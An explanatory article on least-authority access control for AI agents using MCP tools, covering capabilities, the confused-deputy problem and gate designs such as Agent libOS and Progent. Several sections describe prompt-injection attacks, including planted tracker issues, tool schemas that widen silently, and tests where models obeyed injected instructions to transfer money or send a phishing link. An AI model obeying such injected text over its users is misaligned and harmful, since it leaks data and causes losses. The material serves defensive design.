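# Least-authority tool access for AI agents: granting a capability separately from choosing its implementation

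## What is an AI agent's tool, and what does least authority mean?

Least-authority tool access is an approach to securing AI agents that lets an agent cause only the effects its task needs. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a task, chooses a tool to use, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes. A tool is a program, usually one that somebody else writes, hosts and updates. The model itself can only produce text, but it can use tools to send mail, edit files or pay invoices. Most of the ideas behind least authority come from the time-sharing computers of the 1960s and 1970s, where many people ran programs on one machine and one person's program could ruin another's files.

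An agent might read the week's entries in a project's issue tracker every Friday, write a one-page report on them and mail it to the project team. For this it needs to read one tracker and send mail to one list of people. Whether it can do more than that depends on the programs between the model and the outgoing mail.

### One tool call, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol for connecting agents to tools. A server offers tools, and a client, the program that hosts the agent, lists and calls them. The specification's page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes the messages the client and server exchange in the version of 28 July 2026.

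The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns a definition of each tool, which contains a name, a plain-language description, and a machine-readable schema of the arguments and values the tool accepts. For the Friday report, the server might offer a tool named `send_team_mail`, with the description "Send a message to the project team" and three text arguments, `to`, `subject` and `body`. The schema might allow only one value for `to`, the address of the team's mailing list.

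The client then places these definitions in the text that the model reads. After drafting the report, the model outputs the name `send_team_mail` and a value for each argument. This output is only text, and no mail is sent until the client acts on it. MCP tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model may choose and invoke them on its own. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

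Next the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. Since the July revision, each request also includes the protocol version and the client's identity, so that any copy of the server can answer it. A sample request in the blog post on that revision searches for "otters" and identifies the client as "my-app", version 1.0 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but the client provides these details itself, so they don't prove who sent the request.

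Last, the server matches the tool's name to a piece of its own code and runs it. In this example, the code logs in to the mail system with the password of a mail account, which the server's operator stored on the server. Neither the model nor the client handles the password. The mail system receives a valid login and a message to deliver, but nothing that shows that a language model composed the request, or for which task. The server returns a result, the client adds it to the model's text, and the loop repeats.

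The credential therefore belongs to the server, and it may allow much more than the tool needs. An ordinary mail account can send to any address. The schema allows only one address, which keeps the Friday report inside the team as long as some program checks it. Under the specification, servers must validate all inputs and implement access controls, and clients should show the user the arguments before sending them.

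### Prompt injection

A language model reads the user's task, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls as one run of text, and any of them can contain instructions. Prompt injection is text in this material that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. In the Friday task, a stranger could file an issue that ends with a request to forward the whole tracker to an outside address, and the agent might comply. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that the same mechanism also produces behaviour users want. For example, an agent summarising one issue may find that it depends on a second and summarise both, which gives a better answer. They distinguish such cases by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have trouble establishing where an instruction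 came from. Developers can train a model to ignore injected text, but training only makes an attack less likely to succeed. In the paper's example, a check correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, and an attacker can look for the 1% it lets through.

For that reason, a growing number of designs treat the model as untrusted and use controls outside it to limit what its requests can do. These limits hold even if an attacker has fooled the model.

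### Least privilege

The usual starting point for setting the limits is the principle of least privilege. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that interact, which makes unintended uses of privilege less likely. And if a privilege may have been misused, there are fewer programs to audit.

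Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the list of everyone on the flight. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to a manager at the right level. The restriction determines who decides whether to release it, and does not presume that the reservation agent is dishonest. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted lack of access to be the default, and a check on every access to every object. But they cautioned that their principles "serve best as warnings" that a design needs a closer look.

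Under least authority, the agent doing the Friday task can only read this tracker and write to this address. If those limits are enforced, the stranger's issue cannot cause the agent to mail the tracker to an outsider. It could still cause the agent to include a false sentence in the report, because the task requires the agent to write to the team.

Agents make the principle harder to apply. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can work out the necessary permissions once. An agent's task isn't known until the user types it, so the permissions it needs can change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue at GitLab, a site that hosts software projects, and then to summarise the same issue. The agent needs permission to write in one box on one page to comment, but needs no write permission to summarise.

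### Ambient authority and capabilities

Most programs run without any such list. They use ambient authority, which a program can exercise because of who runs it, without presenting a specific grant. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. Solitaire needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game. On the desktop systems of the time, it could also search the user's mail and sell what it found without breaking any rule of the operating system.

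Miller and Shapiro trace the excess to the way programs refer to things, and they show it with two Unix commands. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` copies one file to another. The shell, which is the program that takes the user's typed commands, hands `cp` two strings of characters. A string opens nothing by itself, so `cp` has to look up both names with the user's own rights. And since the user might type any name at all, `cp` must be able to reach every file that the user can reach. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result by a different route. Here the shell opens the two files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are open channels, one for reading and one for writing. Those channels are all the authority the copying takes. (On an ordinary Unix system `cat` has the user's full rights as well. It just has no need of them.)

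A file descriptor works much like a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to use the object named on it. The idea goes back to a design that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn published in 1966, in which each running computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to one object and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read, write or execute. A program uses an entry by giving its position in the list. Miller and Shapiro, who build on this design, stress that a capability indivisibly combines a reference to an object with the permission and the means to use it.

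The word "capability" has other meanings too. AI researchers often use it to mean a model's skill, and in MCP "capabilities" are the optional features that a client or server supports. The closest thing in MCP to a capability in the security sense is the handle, a string such as `bsk_a1b2c3` that a server gives out so that the model can refer to the same shopping basket in a later call. For servers that authenticate their callers, Model Context Protocol describes a handle as "a name, not a capability", and the server should check at every call that the caller may use that basket. If a server doesn't authenticate its callers, anyone who has the string can use the basket, so the string should be hard to guess and should expire. The model carries these strings as plain text, so a prompt injection that gets it to repeat one also gives away the right to use the basket.

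### The confused deputy

A mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, clearly shows the trouble with bare names. Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, about eleven years later.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in the directory SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about which language features people used to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file named BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

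Hardy considers the obvious fixes, and none of them works. The compiler could refuse to write to other people's directories, but users have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people might be entitled to write there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler each time another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and other kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

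He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. Capabilities avoid this problem. The compiler has a capability to the statistics file and uses it to write statistics. A user who wants debugging output passes in a capability to the place where it should go, so a user without a capability to BILL cannot send output there. The compiler handles no file names and performs no checks.

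Hardy calls this anecdote "nearly true". He was an architect at a company with its own capability-based operating system, so his remarks on how small and fast that system turned out deserve some caution, but his reasoning about the compiler holds without them.

The mail server in the Friday task is like the compiler because it takes a destination from its caller, as a string in the argument `to`, and sends with its own account. If the code skips the check, the caller can have the server send mail to any address the account can reach. A capability to the team's list would prevent this. It would offer less protection against an injected instruction that stays within the agent's proper rights. An agent that may read the tracker and write to the team can still send the team something from the tracker that half of them should not see. Hardy also warns that some systems that added capabilities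 to traditional mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages, which matters for tools built on top of ordinary accounts and passwords.

### Permission and authority

The examples so far have used "right" and "authority" loosely. The phrase "least authority" depends on a distinction that Miller (2006) draws in *Robust Composition*. Permission covers what a program may do directly to an object, while authority covers every effect the program can cause, directly or through other programs.

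Miller illustrates this with two programs, Alice and Bob, and the Unix file `/etc/passwd`, which lists the accounts on a machine. Alice has permission to write the file. Bob doesn't, but may send messages to Alice, whose code writes whatever text Bob sends into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write the file, even though nothing in the table of permissions connects Bob to it. If a programmer changes Alice's code to accept only a new password for an existing account, Bob's authority shrinks without any change in permissions.

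Permissions are easy to look up. Authority depends on what programs will do, which nobody can calculate in general, so Miller works with bounds. Call the true answer EA, for eventual authority: all the access, direct or indirect, that the programs will ever come to have. A much larger set, TA, follows from the wiring alone. To find it, an analyst assumes that every program is hostile and counts everything that any chain of permissions could reach. In between lies BA, for which the analyst also takes into account how some of the programs behave. The sets nest:

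EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If an access is missing from BA or TA, it is also missing from EA, so either bound can show that an arrangement is safe. TA takes less computation, but an analyst who relies on it will reject many harmless arrangements. Fewer are rejected with BA, but it holds only as long as the programs behave as the analyst assumed.

For the Friday agent, TA includes mail to any address, because the agent can call the server and the server's account can write to anyone. BA can include only mail to the team, because a few lines of server code check `to`.

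Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle calls for least permission or least authority, and he considers the difference enormous. For example, an agent that may call only one tool has very little permission, but if the code behind that tool runs any command it receives, the agent's authority extends to everything the server's account can do. Miller's definitions are informal and cover only overt effects, not covert channels such as signals hidden in timing. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal versions for a small object-oriented calculus.

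### The four parts of the weekly report

In everyday speech, "the agent can mail the team" covers four separate things, and any of them can change while the others stay put.

The visible tool, `send_team_mail`, is an item on the list from which the model chooses. The listing doesn't prove that the model is allowed to use the tool, since the server may still refuse the call. Removing the tool from the list hides it from the model but doesn't revoke any authority, because the server's mail account works as before.

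The capability to mail the team is a right to send messages to that one list, in a form the agent cannot forge. Someone at the company has to decide that the agent should have it. The grant is the record of that decision, including its limits and duration. "May send mail to the team" does not specify a program, mail company or version number.

The interface is the part of the tool given to the model: the name, the description, and the schema with its three arguments and one permitted address. The model can act on the description as well as use it for information, and Christodorescu and colleagues count MCP descriptions among the instructions that agents take in from outside. The schema can be strict or loose. For example, a schema that only requires an object accepts any object, whatever fields it contains.

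The last part is the implementation, which is the code that runs when the client calls the tool, together with the service behind it. The provider is whoever runs the server, and it supplies the implementation. The interface does not identify which implementation is used. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's name need only be unique within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. Server names may not be unique either. One implementation of `send_team_mail` might check the address and send the message through the company's mail system, while another might pass it to an outside mailing service. The model would fill in the same three arguments for both, and the team would get the same report on Friday, but in the second case the outside service would also have a copy.

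## Why separate permission to act from the program that acts?

Suppose the Friday report has run for a month. In that time, the mail server's operators have made three routine changes. They added a tool, `search_mailbox`, which reads old messages in the account. They gave `send_team_mail` a fourth argument, `cc`, which accepts any address. They also switched delivery from the company's own mail system to an outside mailing service. Whether the agent may use these changes depends on what someone at the company approved at the start.

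### Three things a user can approve

One option is to approve the whole server. The agent can then use anything the server offers, now or later, so it can search the mailbox, copy in strangers and use the new delivery service without further approval. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a stricter scheme, which Metere reports is already running in production. A server must present a clearance before the client admits it, and the client accepts only the tools on its list for that server.

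With a list like that, the user approves tools by name. The list blocks `search_mailbox` because its name is new. But `send_team_mail` is still approved because its name hasn't changed, and that approval also covers the `cc` argument.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, checked how existing software handles such a change. They built a server that altered its `read_file` tool in the middle of a session. The new version kept the same name and description but dropped a sandbox restriction and added an argument called `webhookUrl`. The clients they tested then called the tool with a value that only the new schema allowed. They surveyed eight products, running four, reading the source code of one, and relying on documentation for the other three. None of the six products whose behaviour they could determine asks for a new approval when a schema widens, and the documentation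 of the remaining two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, describes no such check. The code editor VS Code, for example, ties each approval to an identifier derived from the tool's name, so the approval survives any change that leaves the name alone.

They also tested a case very similar to the Friday task. A tool named `send_report` could at first send only to a team's address, but later gained a CC field. A message in the inbox told the agent to forward reports to an outsider. When the client accepted every update, the report was sent to the outsider. The test replaced the model with a script that follows every injected instruction, so it measures the client's checks, not how susceptible a real model is to the injection.

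In some designs, a "capability" is still an approval of a named tool. In Acharya and Gupta's *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), a capability is a signed token that identifies one tool, restricts the arguments the agent may pass, limits the operation to reading, writing or executing, and expires after a set time. A token for `send_team_mail` that lists only `to`, `subject` and `body` would block a call with a `cc` value. But if the company moved to a server whose tool is named `post_message`, someone would have to issue a new token.

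The remaining option is to approve the capability itself ("may send mail to the team") and let any suitable implementation carry it out. The table compares what the three approvals cover after the month's changes and after a further switch to a different server.

| Change | Approval of the server | Approval of `send_team_mail` by name | Approval of "may send mail to the team" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool `search_mailbox` | Yes | No | No |
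| `cc` accepts any address | Yes | Yes | Only for the team's address |
| An outside service delivers the mail | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the grant restricts who may deliver |
| The company switches to another server | No | No | Yes, if the new server can do the job within the limits |

The capability produces the most sensible result in the first two rows. It does no better than the others in the third, where an outside company now receives a copy of every report under an approval that didn't name it. The company granting the capability could add a condition about who may handle the text, but only if someone thinks of it. The last row shows the capability's convenience, but it also leaves open who judges whether a new server is suitable, which a later section covers.

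### A precedent: Fuchsia

Google's Fuchsia operating system already lets a program request an interface while the program's environment decides what supplies it. Fuchsia runs software as components. According to its documentation, a component can interact with the rest of the system only through a few numbered handles it receives and the capabilities in its namespace, a private directory of things it can open.

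Fuchsia's system log is a simple example. Each component has a manifest, a file that lists what it needs and what it supplies. A sample manifest in *RFC-0155*, a Fuchsia design document, contains a `use` entry for the protocol `fuchsia.logger.LogSink`, but the entry does not identify the program that keeps the log. A component that can keep one declares the protocol in its own manifest and uses an `expose` entry to make it available to its parent. The parent then uses an `offer` entry to pass it to the component that needs it. As Fuchsia's *Connect components* explains, a component can use another component's capability only if such a route exists. To replace the logging program, a developer changes the route and leaves the component that writes log entries unchanged.

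When a client component in Fuchsia opens the connection, the component manager, which starts and connects components, finds the provider and forwards one end of a communication channel to it. The client holds the other end. The two components then communicate directly, "with no arbiter in the middle" (*Life of a protocol open*).

On such a system, the Friday agent would request a protocol for sending mail to the team, and the company's configuration would connect the agent to either the internal mail system or the outside service. The agent could not use that connection to reach the mailbox, because nobody had routed the mailbox to the agent.

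The precedent has limits. Nothing inspects the messages once a connection exists, so the protection depends on the channel being narrow. A channel that takes a destination address as text would bring back the problem of Tymshare's compiler. A route also leads only to a component declared to supply the protocol. That component may fail when it runs, and a package update can break the route. An older version of the same page lists a few capabilities that the framework gives to components without any parent offering them, including a handle to the component's own package. Finally, an agent's needs are not fixed like those of a Fuchsia component or a phone app.

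Fuchsia shows that the separation can work for ordinary programs. The argument for using it with agents has four premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

### Tools change more often than intentions

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is a census of the public MCP registry, a directory where anyone can publish a server. In August 2026 the registry held 21,643 servers, 8,900 of which had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network addresses between versions, and half of those that changed did so within a day of first publication. Among the 8,900 servers, 370 (4.2%) kept their name in the registry while moving to a different host. The protocol does not notify installed clients of such a move. Kraishan expects that most of the moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish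 a migration from a takeover.

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers and compared the tools each server started with against those in its latest version. Developers had modified 32.5% of the tools and deprecated another 22.1%. They also tested remotely hosted servers every week, and found that 72.7% worked in the first week but only 52.0% in the twelfth. If a user's approval names one server, there is a fair chance that the server will stop working within a few months, while the user still wants the report.

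These figures count published changes, which may not alter what a tool does. The registry in Kraishan's census does not store tool definitions, and the most common change was a rewritten description. Most of its servers had published only one version, so those that changed make up about 21% of the whole registry. Behaviour may also be steadier than the published text. *ProbeID* (2026) reports a test in which researchers sent the same requests to 59 tools twice, 24 hours apart. Four tools gave answers that differed by more than their normal variation, and three of those belonged to a weather server, whose answers should change. However, one day is a short time, and the researchers had screened the servers for reputation and pinned them to exact versions.

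There is less evidence for the other half of the premise, because none of these works measured how often people's intentions change. A wish to mail the team every Friday can last a year. But the user in the GitLab example changes what the agent needs from one request to the next, even though the tools stay the same. The premise is convincing for standing jobs like the weekly report, but a lasting grant would probably be too broad for one-off requests.

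### A visible tool is not a right

A company may run one agent for all its staff. The agent might have a tool that messages every employee, which the communications office needs but nobody else should use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats it as normal for the organisation that deploys an agent to expose tools that a particular user has no right to use. The review distinguishes the human user, the deploying organisation, the agent, any helper agents it starts, and the tool. It concludes that a system should decide on authorization at each call, for a particular person and task, rather than once when the agent starts up.

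*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) applies the same idea to tools that an agent discovers while it runs. In this design, the agent cannot use a new tool until a privileged part of the system assigns the tool to a set of capabilities. The design treats all model output as proposals, which a separate, deterministic layer accepts or refuses. The paper reports no tests of the design.

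On many existing servers, though, an agent that can see a tool can in practice use it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) compares MCP with Android, where the operating system checks permissions at the point of access, whatever the app's own code does. MCP has no such common layer, so each server's developers write their own checks. Some servers accept every call without checking. Many check once and store the result, so a different agent can later use the first one's authorization. Fewer check again when the caller changes. If a server accepts every call, a grant stored elsewhere has no effect unless another program blocks unauthorized calls.

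### A stable grant can be reviewed and revoked

A manager can read the permission "may send mail to the team, until December" and decide whether it is still right. Far fewer people could judge a schema, and fewer still would do so every time it changed. To estimate how often that would be, Ameur and colleagues replayed 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and counted the questions that users would have to answer under different approval rules about tools they had already approved. A rule that accepts only the exact definition the user saw would have produced 2,004 questions. In 807 of those cases, only the description or title had changed. Their own rule, which requires a question when a new schema might allow something the old one did not, would have produced 645, and they worry that even this many would "still invite rubber-stamping".

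Few users would run all 39 packages, so a typical person would see fewer questions. However, the researchers sampled at most 20 releases of each package. Users might plausibly stop reading the questions, but the researchers did not study how people respond to them.

A separate grant is also easier to withdraw, because the company can cancel one record without searching for every server and client that holds an approval related to mail. This works only if the program that sends the mail depends on the grant. A server that keeps its own password for the mail account can continue sending after the company cancels the record.

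Stability also has a drawback: the manager may never review the grant if nothing prompts them to. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a related problem in which servers request more permissions as they add features, and nobody removes those permissions when the features go away (*MCP-38*, 2026). Grants written in plain language could accumulate in the same way. The agent may keep its right to write to everyone on the mailing list after the project ends. Or the team may add an outside contractor to the list, and the unchanged grant would then let the agent send company information to the contractor. An expiry date helps, and a later section discusses how to set one.

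### A new provider should inherit no more than the grant

When a server moves to a new host but keeps its name, an approval of the server gives the new host all the access the old one had. A separate grant should give the new host only the right to send mail to the team. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) includes a small working example of this separation in a system for investigating intrusions into cloud accounts. The system's agent calls each capability without knowing how the code behind it works, and each tool runs under its own cloud role with only the permissions listed for that tool. A developer could therefore rewrite a tool and run the new code under the old role, and the cloud provider would still refuse any action outside that role's permissions.

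Without something like those roles, the wording of a grant limits very little. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) gives this gap a formal definition, for tools that work with files. Let Reach(t) be everything that tool t can read or write, and B(t; d) the scope that its stated purpose implies in a given deployment d, meaning a particular server version, configuration, workspace and set of files. The tool has excess access when

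Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d)

that is, when it can reach at least one file outside the implied scope. A tool for working in one code repository might also be able to read the user's credentials elsewhere on the disk. Its name and the directory it starts in give a hint of what its developer intended, but neither confines it.

Two implementations can also differ in ways the grant doesn't cover. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a case from the MCP server for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both accept a `create_repository` call that contains only a name, but the older version creates a public repository and the newer one creates a private repository. A grant of "may create repositories" permits both, yet one of them publishes the user's code. When the researchers explicitly set `private` to true, both versions behaved the same. They found a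 similar difference in a server for Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the older of two successive test releases left public network access on by default.

Probably the most serious objection to interchangeable implementations is that the company can only limit effects it has thought of, and a repository's default visibility is easy to overlook. This is also the main reason some researchers would tie approval to the exact code that somebody examined (discussed in a later section).

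### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents the most complete agent design based on the idea that seeing a tool does not give an agent permission to use it. Agent libOS is a runtime, the layer of software that runs an agent and carries out its requests. Zhang designed it for agents that change after deployment. Such an agent can load packages of instructions called Skills, write its own tools, start child agents, connect to remote servers, and save its state so that others can start from it. Each of these lets the agent request more than before. If the runtime let an agent use any tool it could see, the agent could gain authority simply by loading a Skill.

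The design separates three planes. Operation admission determines whether the agent may perform an operation on a resource. Information-flow admission determines whether particular data may go to a particular recipient. The evidence plane records what the agent attempted and what happened.

For a process p, which is one running agent, and a request r, the rule for operations is

OpAdmit(p, r) ≡ live(p) ∧ cap(C, r) ∧ ceiling(M, r) ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)

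The symbol ∧ means "and", so all six conditions have to hold. In the case of the Friday mail they work as follows:

- `live`: the process that makes the request is still active.
- `cap`: C, the set of capabilities that the process holds, includes one for sending to this list. A capability can have an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. An explicit refusal overrides a permission.
- `ceiling`: M, the manifest for the task, permits the operation. The host, meaning the people and software that set up the runtime, writes the manifest. If the agent has a general right to mail the whole company but the manifest for the weekly report allows only the team, the agent can mail only the team.
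- `policyOrHuman`: a fixed policy allows the request or a person approves it.
- `budget`: the process has enough left of its allowance of calls, data and computing time.
- `primitive`: the request goes through a concrete, typed operation, at which the runtime works out the actual resource and checks it. A check in some outer wrapper around the tool isn't enough.

All the conditions must hold, so none can make up for another. A person who clicks "approve" can't supply a missing capability, a generous manifest creates no rights, and having budget left doesn't authorise anything. The ceiling depends on the host writing an explicit manifest. Without one, the runtime keeps a default record that limits what the agent can later request, but the host can still grant more.

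Information-flow admission deals with leaks an agent can cause while acting within its rights, such as mailing confidential tracker entries to the team. In Agent libOS, data carries labels for its sensitivity, owner and reliability, and the host keeps a register of how sensitive the data sent to each recipient may be. If a tracker issue is labelled confidential and the mailing list is cleared only for ordinary material, the runtime blocks a message containing it even though all six conditions above hold. Where the register permits exceptions, a person can release that exact message to that recipient once. These checks assume that the issue was labelled correctly.

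No record in the evidence plane counts as a credential. For example, a log entry showing that a manager approved last Friday's message does not authorise this Friday's.

Zhang then states the invariant that the planes should preserve. Let A be the action surface, meaning everything the model can see and request. Let C_ext be the agent's authority over resources that already exist or lie outside the runtime, and M the ceiling as before. With Δ⁺ for an expansion, or for a loosening in the case of the ceiling,

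Δ⁺A ⇏ Δ⁺C_ext  and  Δ⁺A ⇏ Δ⁺M

The struck-out arrow means "does not imply". An agent that loads a Skill for handling mail can see new mail tools but gains no new right to send mail. The invariant rules out gaining authority only because the list of tools got longer. An agent can still gain authority in other ways. The host can grant more, an agent that creates a new object normally receives the right to use it, and some trusted packages come with a fresh private workspace.

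For an MCP tool in Agent libOS, the host registers a particular item on a particular server, and the agent's capability refers to that item rather than to any program that could do the same job. Just before a call, the runtime checks a digest, a short fingerprint of the registered specification, and any change in the registration invalidates old grants. If the company moved its mail to another server, the host would have to make a new decision. The design therefore supports separating visibility from authority, but on replacing providers it is closer to the view that approval should cover only what somebody examined.

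### The tests of Agent libOS

Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks covering files, shell commands, child processes, remote calls and attempts by the agent to extend itself. The full runtime completed all 33 and passed the safety checks on each. None of the 119 effects was unauthorized, and the runtime refused none of the 119 permitted ones.

Zhang ran the same tasks through three simpler arrangements for comparison. With a plain wrapper that passed tool calls straight through, only 13 tasks were safe and 20 of 29 effects were unauthorized. A wrapper that requested confirmation also kept only 13 tasks safe. A filter that allowed or blocked whole categories of tools did no better on safety, and it wrongly refused 15 of 24 permitted effects. Zhang built these arrangements by leaving parts out, rather than testing competing products, so their failures where those parts were needed are unsurprising.

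Tests that removed one part of the full runtime at a time are more informative. Without the separation between processes' private memory areas, 2 of 121 effects were unauthorized. Without the rule that a child agent gets no more authority than its parent passes on, 1 of 120 effects was unauthorized. But when Zhang removed the approval check at the concrete operation, no effects were unauthorized, and one task failed to complete. The suite therefore provides little evidence that this check matters for safety, although the design relies heavily on it.

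The other tests used a real language model, in 42 runs. Twelve of them covered maintaining a code repository, handling a customer's refund in a browser, reconciling research sources and analysing data. In the refund task, the agent had to ignore an instruction planted in the customer's text and issue exactly one partial refund. All twelve runs were safe and completed the task. The other 30 runs formed 15 pairs in which the agent had the same authority. In one run of each pair, it saw a short list of tools that it could extend through Skills, and in the other it saw the complete list. The short list took up 7,649 bytes at the start and the complete one 91,759. Every run reached the right result, and 13 of the 15 runs in each group were correct in every respect. At least on these tasks, a developer can evidently cut the visible list by more than nine tenths without changing the agent's authority.

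Zhang cautions that the scripted tasks test the runtime's checks, not a model's judgement, and that the zeros cover only those particular effects and don't measure the risk in open use. All 42 runs used one model and one provider. An injected instruction can still lead the agent to do something harmful that its grant permits, and the runtime can't control what a recipient does with data after delivery.

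When Agent libOS starts an MCP server on the same machine, the server runs as ordinary code under the host's account. The runtime can block calls to the server's mail tool, but if it allows one, the checks don't stop the server's code from reading any file the account can read. Zhang recommends running such servers inside containers or small virtual machines where this access is a concern.

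## How is a grant enforced when the agent calls a tool?

A grant has no effect unless a program enforces it. This program, called a gate, sits between the model and the tools, checks every call the model proposes against the grant, and forwards only the calls the grant allows. In the Friday task, the gate would sit in front of the mail server, and the agent would have no other route to the mail account.

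### Why the gate stays outside the model

Some models obey injected text far more often than others. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gave two small open models delegated office work with an attacker's instruction mixed in. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 trials, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tested a much stronger model, gpt-6.1-sol. The model never attempted the attacker's goal, although the injected text reached it in 141 of 144 sessions. On the same tasks, with no gate in place, deepseek-v4-pro carried out the attacker's goal four times, including once by transferring money and once by sending a colleague a phishing link. A company that switches models may therefore become much easier to attack, even if its grants stay the same.

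A gate's decision doesn't depend on what the model has read. In one of Tran-Truong's tests, the gate refused Qwen's message to an outside address. Qwen was told of the refusal and tried to send the message again. The gate applied the same rule and refused it again.

A gate needs information about both authority and content to decide well. Surapani and colleagues represent authority in a delegation graph, which records who holds it and who passed it on to whom, and content in a provenance graph, which records where each piece came from and where it may go. A stranger's entry in the issue tracker appears only in the provenance graph, so it can supply text for the Friday report but can't authorise a message to anyone. The designs in this section differ mostly in how much of each graph they use.

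### One mail call, check by check

Suppose the model outputs the name `send_team_mail`, with the team's address, a subject and a body.

The gate first identifies the caller, using the identity provided by the host, the trusted software that runs the agent and has logged the user in. It can't rely on the client name in an MCP request, because the client fills that in itself.

Next it looks up the capability the call requires in a table that the company keeps. The table maps `send_team_mail` to "may send mail to the team". The lookup doesn't use the tool's description, so a server can't gain authority by rewriting the description.

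Next, trusted code identifies the resource. An address may be an alias for another list, so the code works out where the message would really go, and the gate compares that destination with the grant. Checking who owns the resource isn't enough. In Liu's example, a user may read a colleague's note because the colleague delegated that right. A server that checks only ownership would deny the user access.

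The gate also compares the remaining arguments with the grant, so the call fails if it includes a `cc` value that the grant doesn't cover. It then checks that the grant hasn't expired, that nobody has revoked it, and that it has uses left.

Finally, some grants also require a person to approve each message. As in Agent libOS, that approval can't replace a missing grant. In another of Liu's examples, a user is allowed to read a calendar note, and an outside tool description asks the agent to forward a secret to an attacker. The user might click "approve" without noticing, but nobody granted the right to send anything to that destination.

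For a call x by principal p (the person or program whose authority counts), to capability c, on resource r, at time t, the whole rule is

Allow(x) ≡ ∃g ∈ G [ active(g, t) ∧ prin(g) = p ∧ cap(g) = c ∧ need(c) ⊆ scopes(g) ∧ r ∈ res(g) ∧ args(x) ∈ lim(g) ] ∧ ( ¬ask(c) ∨ approved(x) )

G is the set of recorded grants, and ∃g means at least one of them satisfies everything in the square brackets. The term need(c) means the scopes, or named kinds of access, the operation requires, and lim(g) is the set of argument values the grant permits. The last part means that either this capability needs no approval or a person has approved this call. Liu states all of these conditions in words except the one on arguments, which the designs below add in different ways.

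A single grant must meet all the conditions in the brackets, so an agent with one grant to read the whole company's addresses and another to mail the team can't combine them to mail the whole company.

### Rules that shrink freely but need approval to grow

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent's limits as a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool when the arguments meet set conditions. For the Friday report, a rule could allow `send_team_mail` only when `to` equals the list's address. Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule matches. When a call is blocked, the model receives an error message with the reason, so it can try another way to finish the task.

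Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, before any outside text arrives, and propose changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do what an email from Alice lists. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model therefore proposes to add tools for reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting. Once the agent has looked up the account name, `alice`, the policy model proposes to allow posts only to `alice`. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

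Progent decides by calculation which of these changes need approval. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and Progent applies it at once. Any other change is an expansion and waits for approval. To tell them apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. For each tool, the solver checks whether

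∀v: Φ_P′(v) ⇒ Φ_P(v)

where v stands for the argument values, and Φ_P(v) is true when no forbidding rule in P matches them and at least one allowing rule does. A single set of values that only the new policy allows is enough to make the change an expansion. A policy that drops one recipient and adds another is therefore an expansion too, even though it is no longer than before. In the example, adding the Slack tools requires approval, limiting posts to `alice` doesn't, and adding a tool that sends mail to the outsider does. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, even if an attacker has fooled the policy model.

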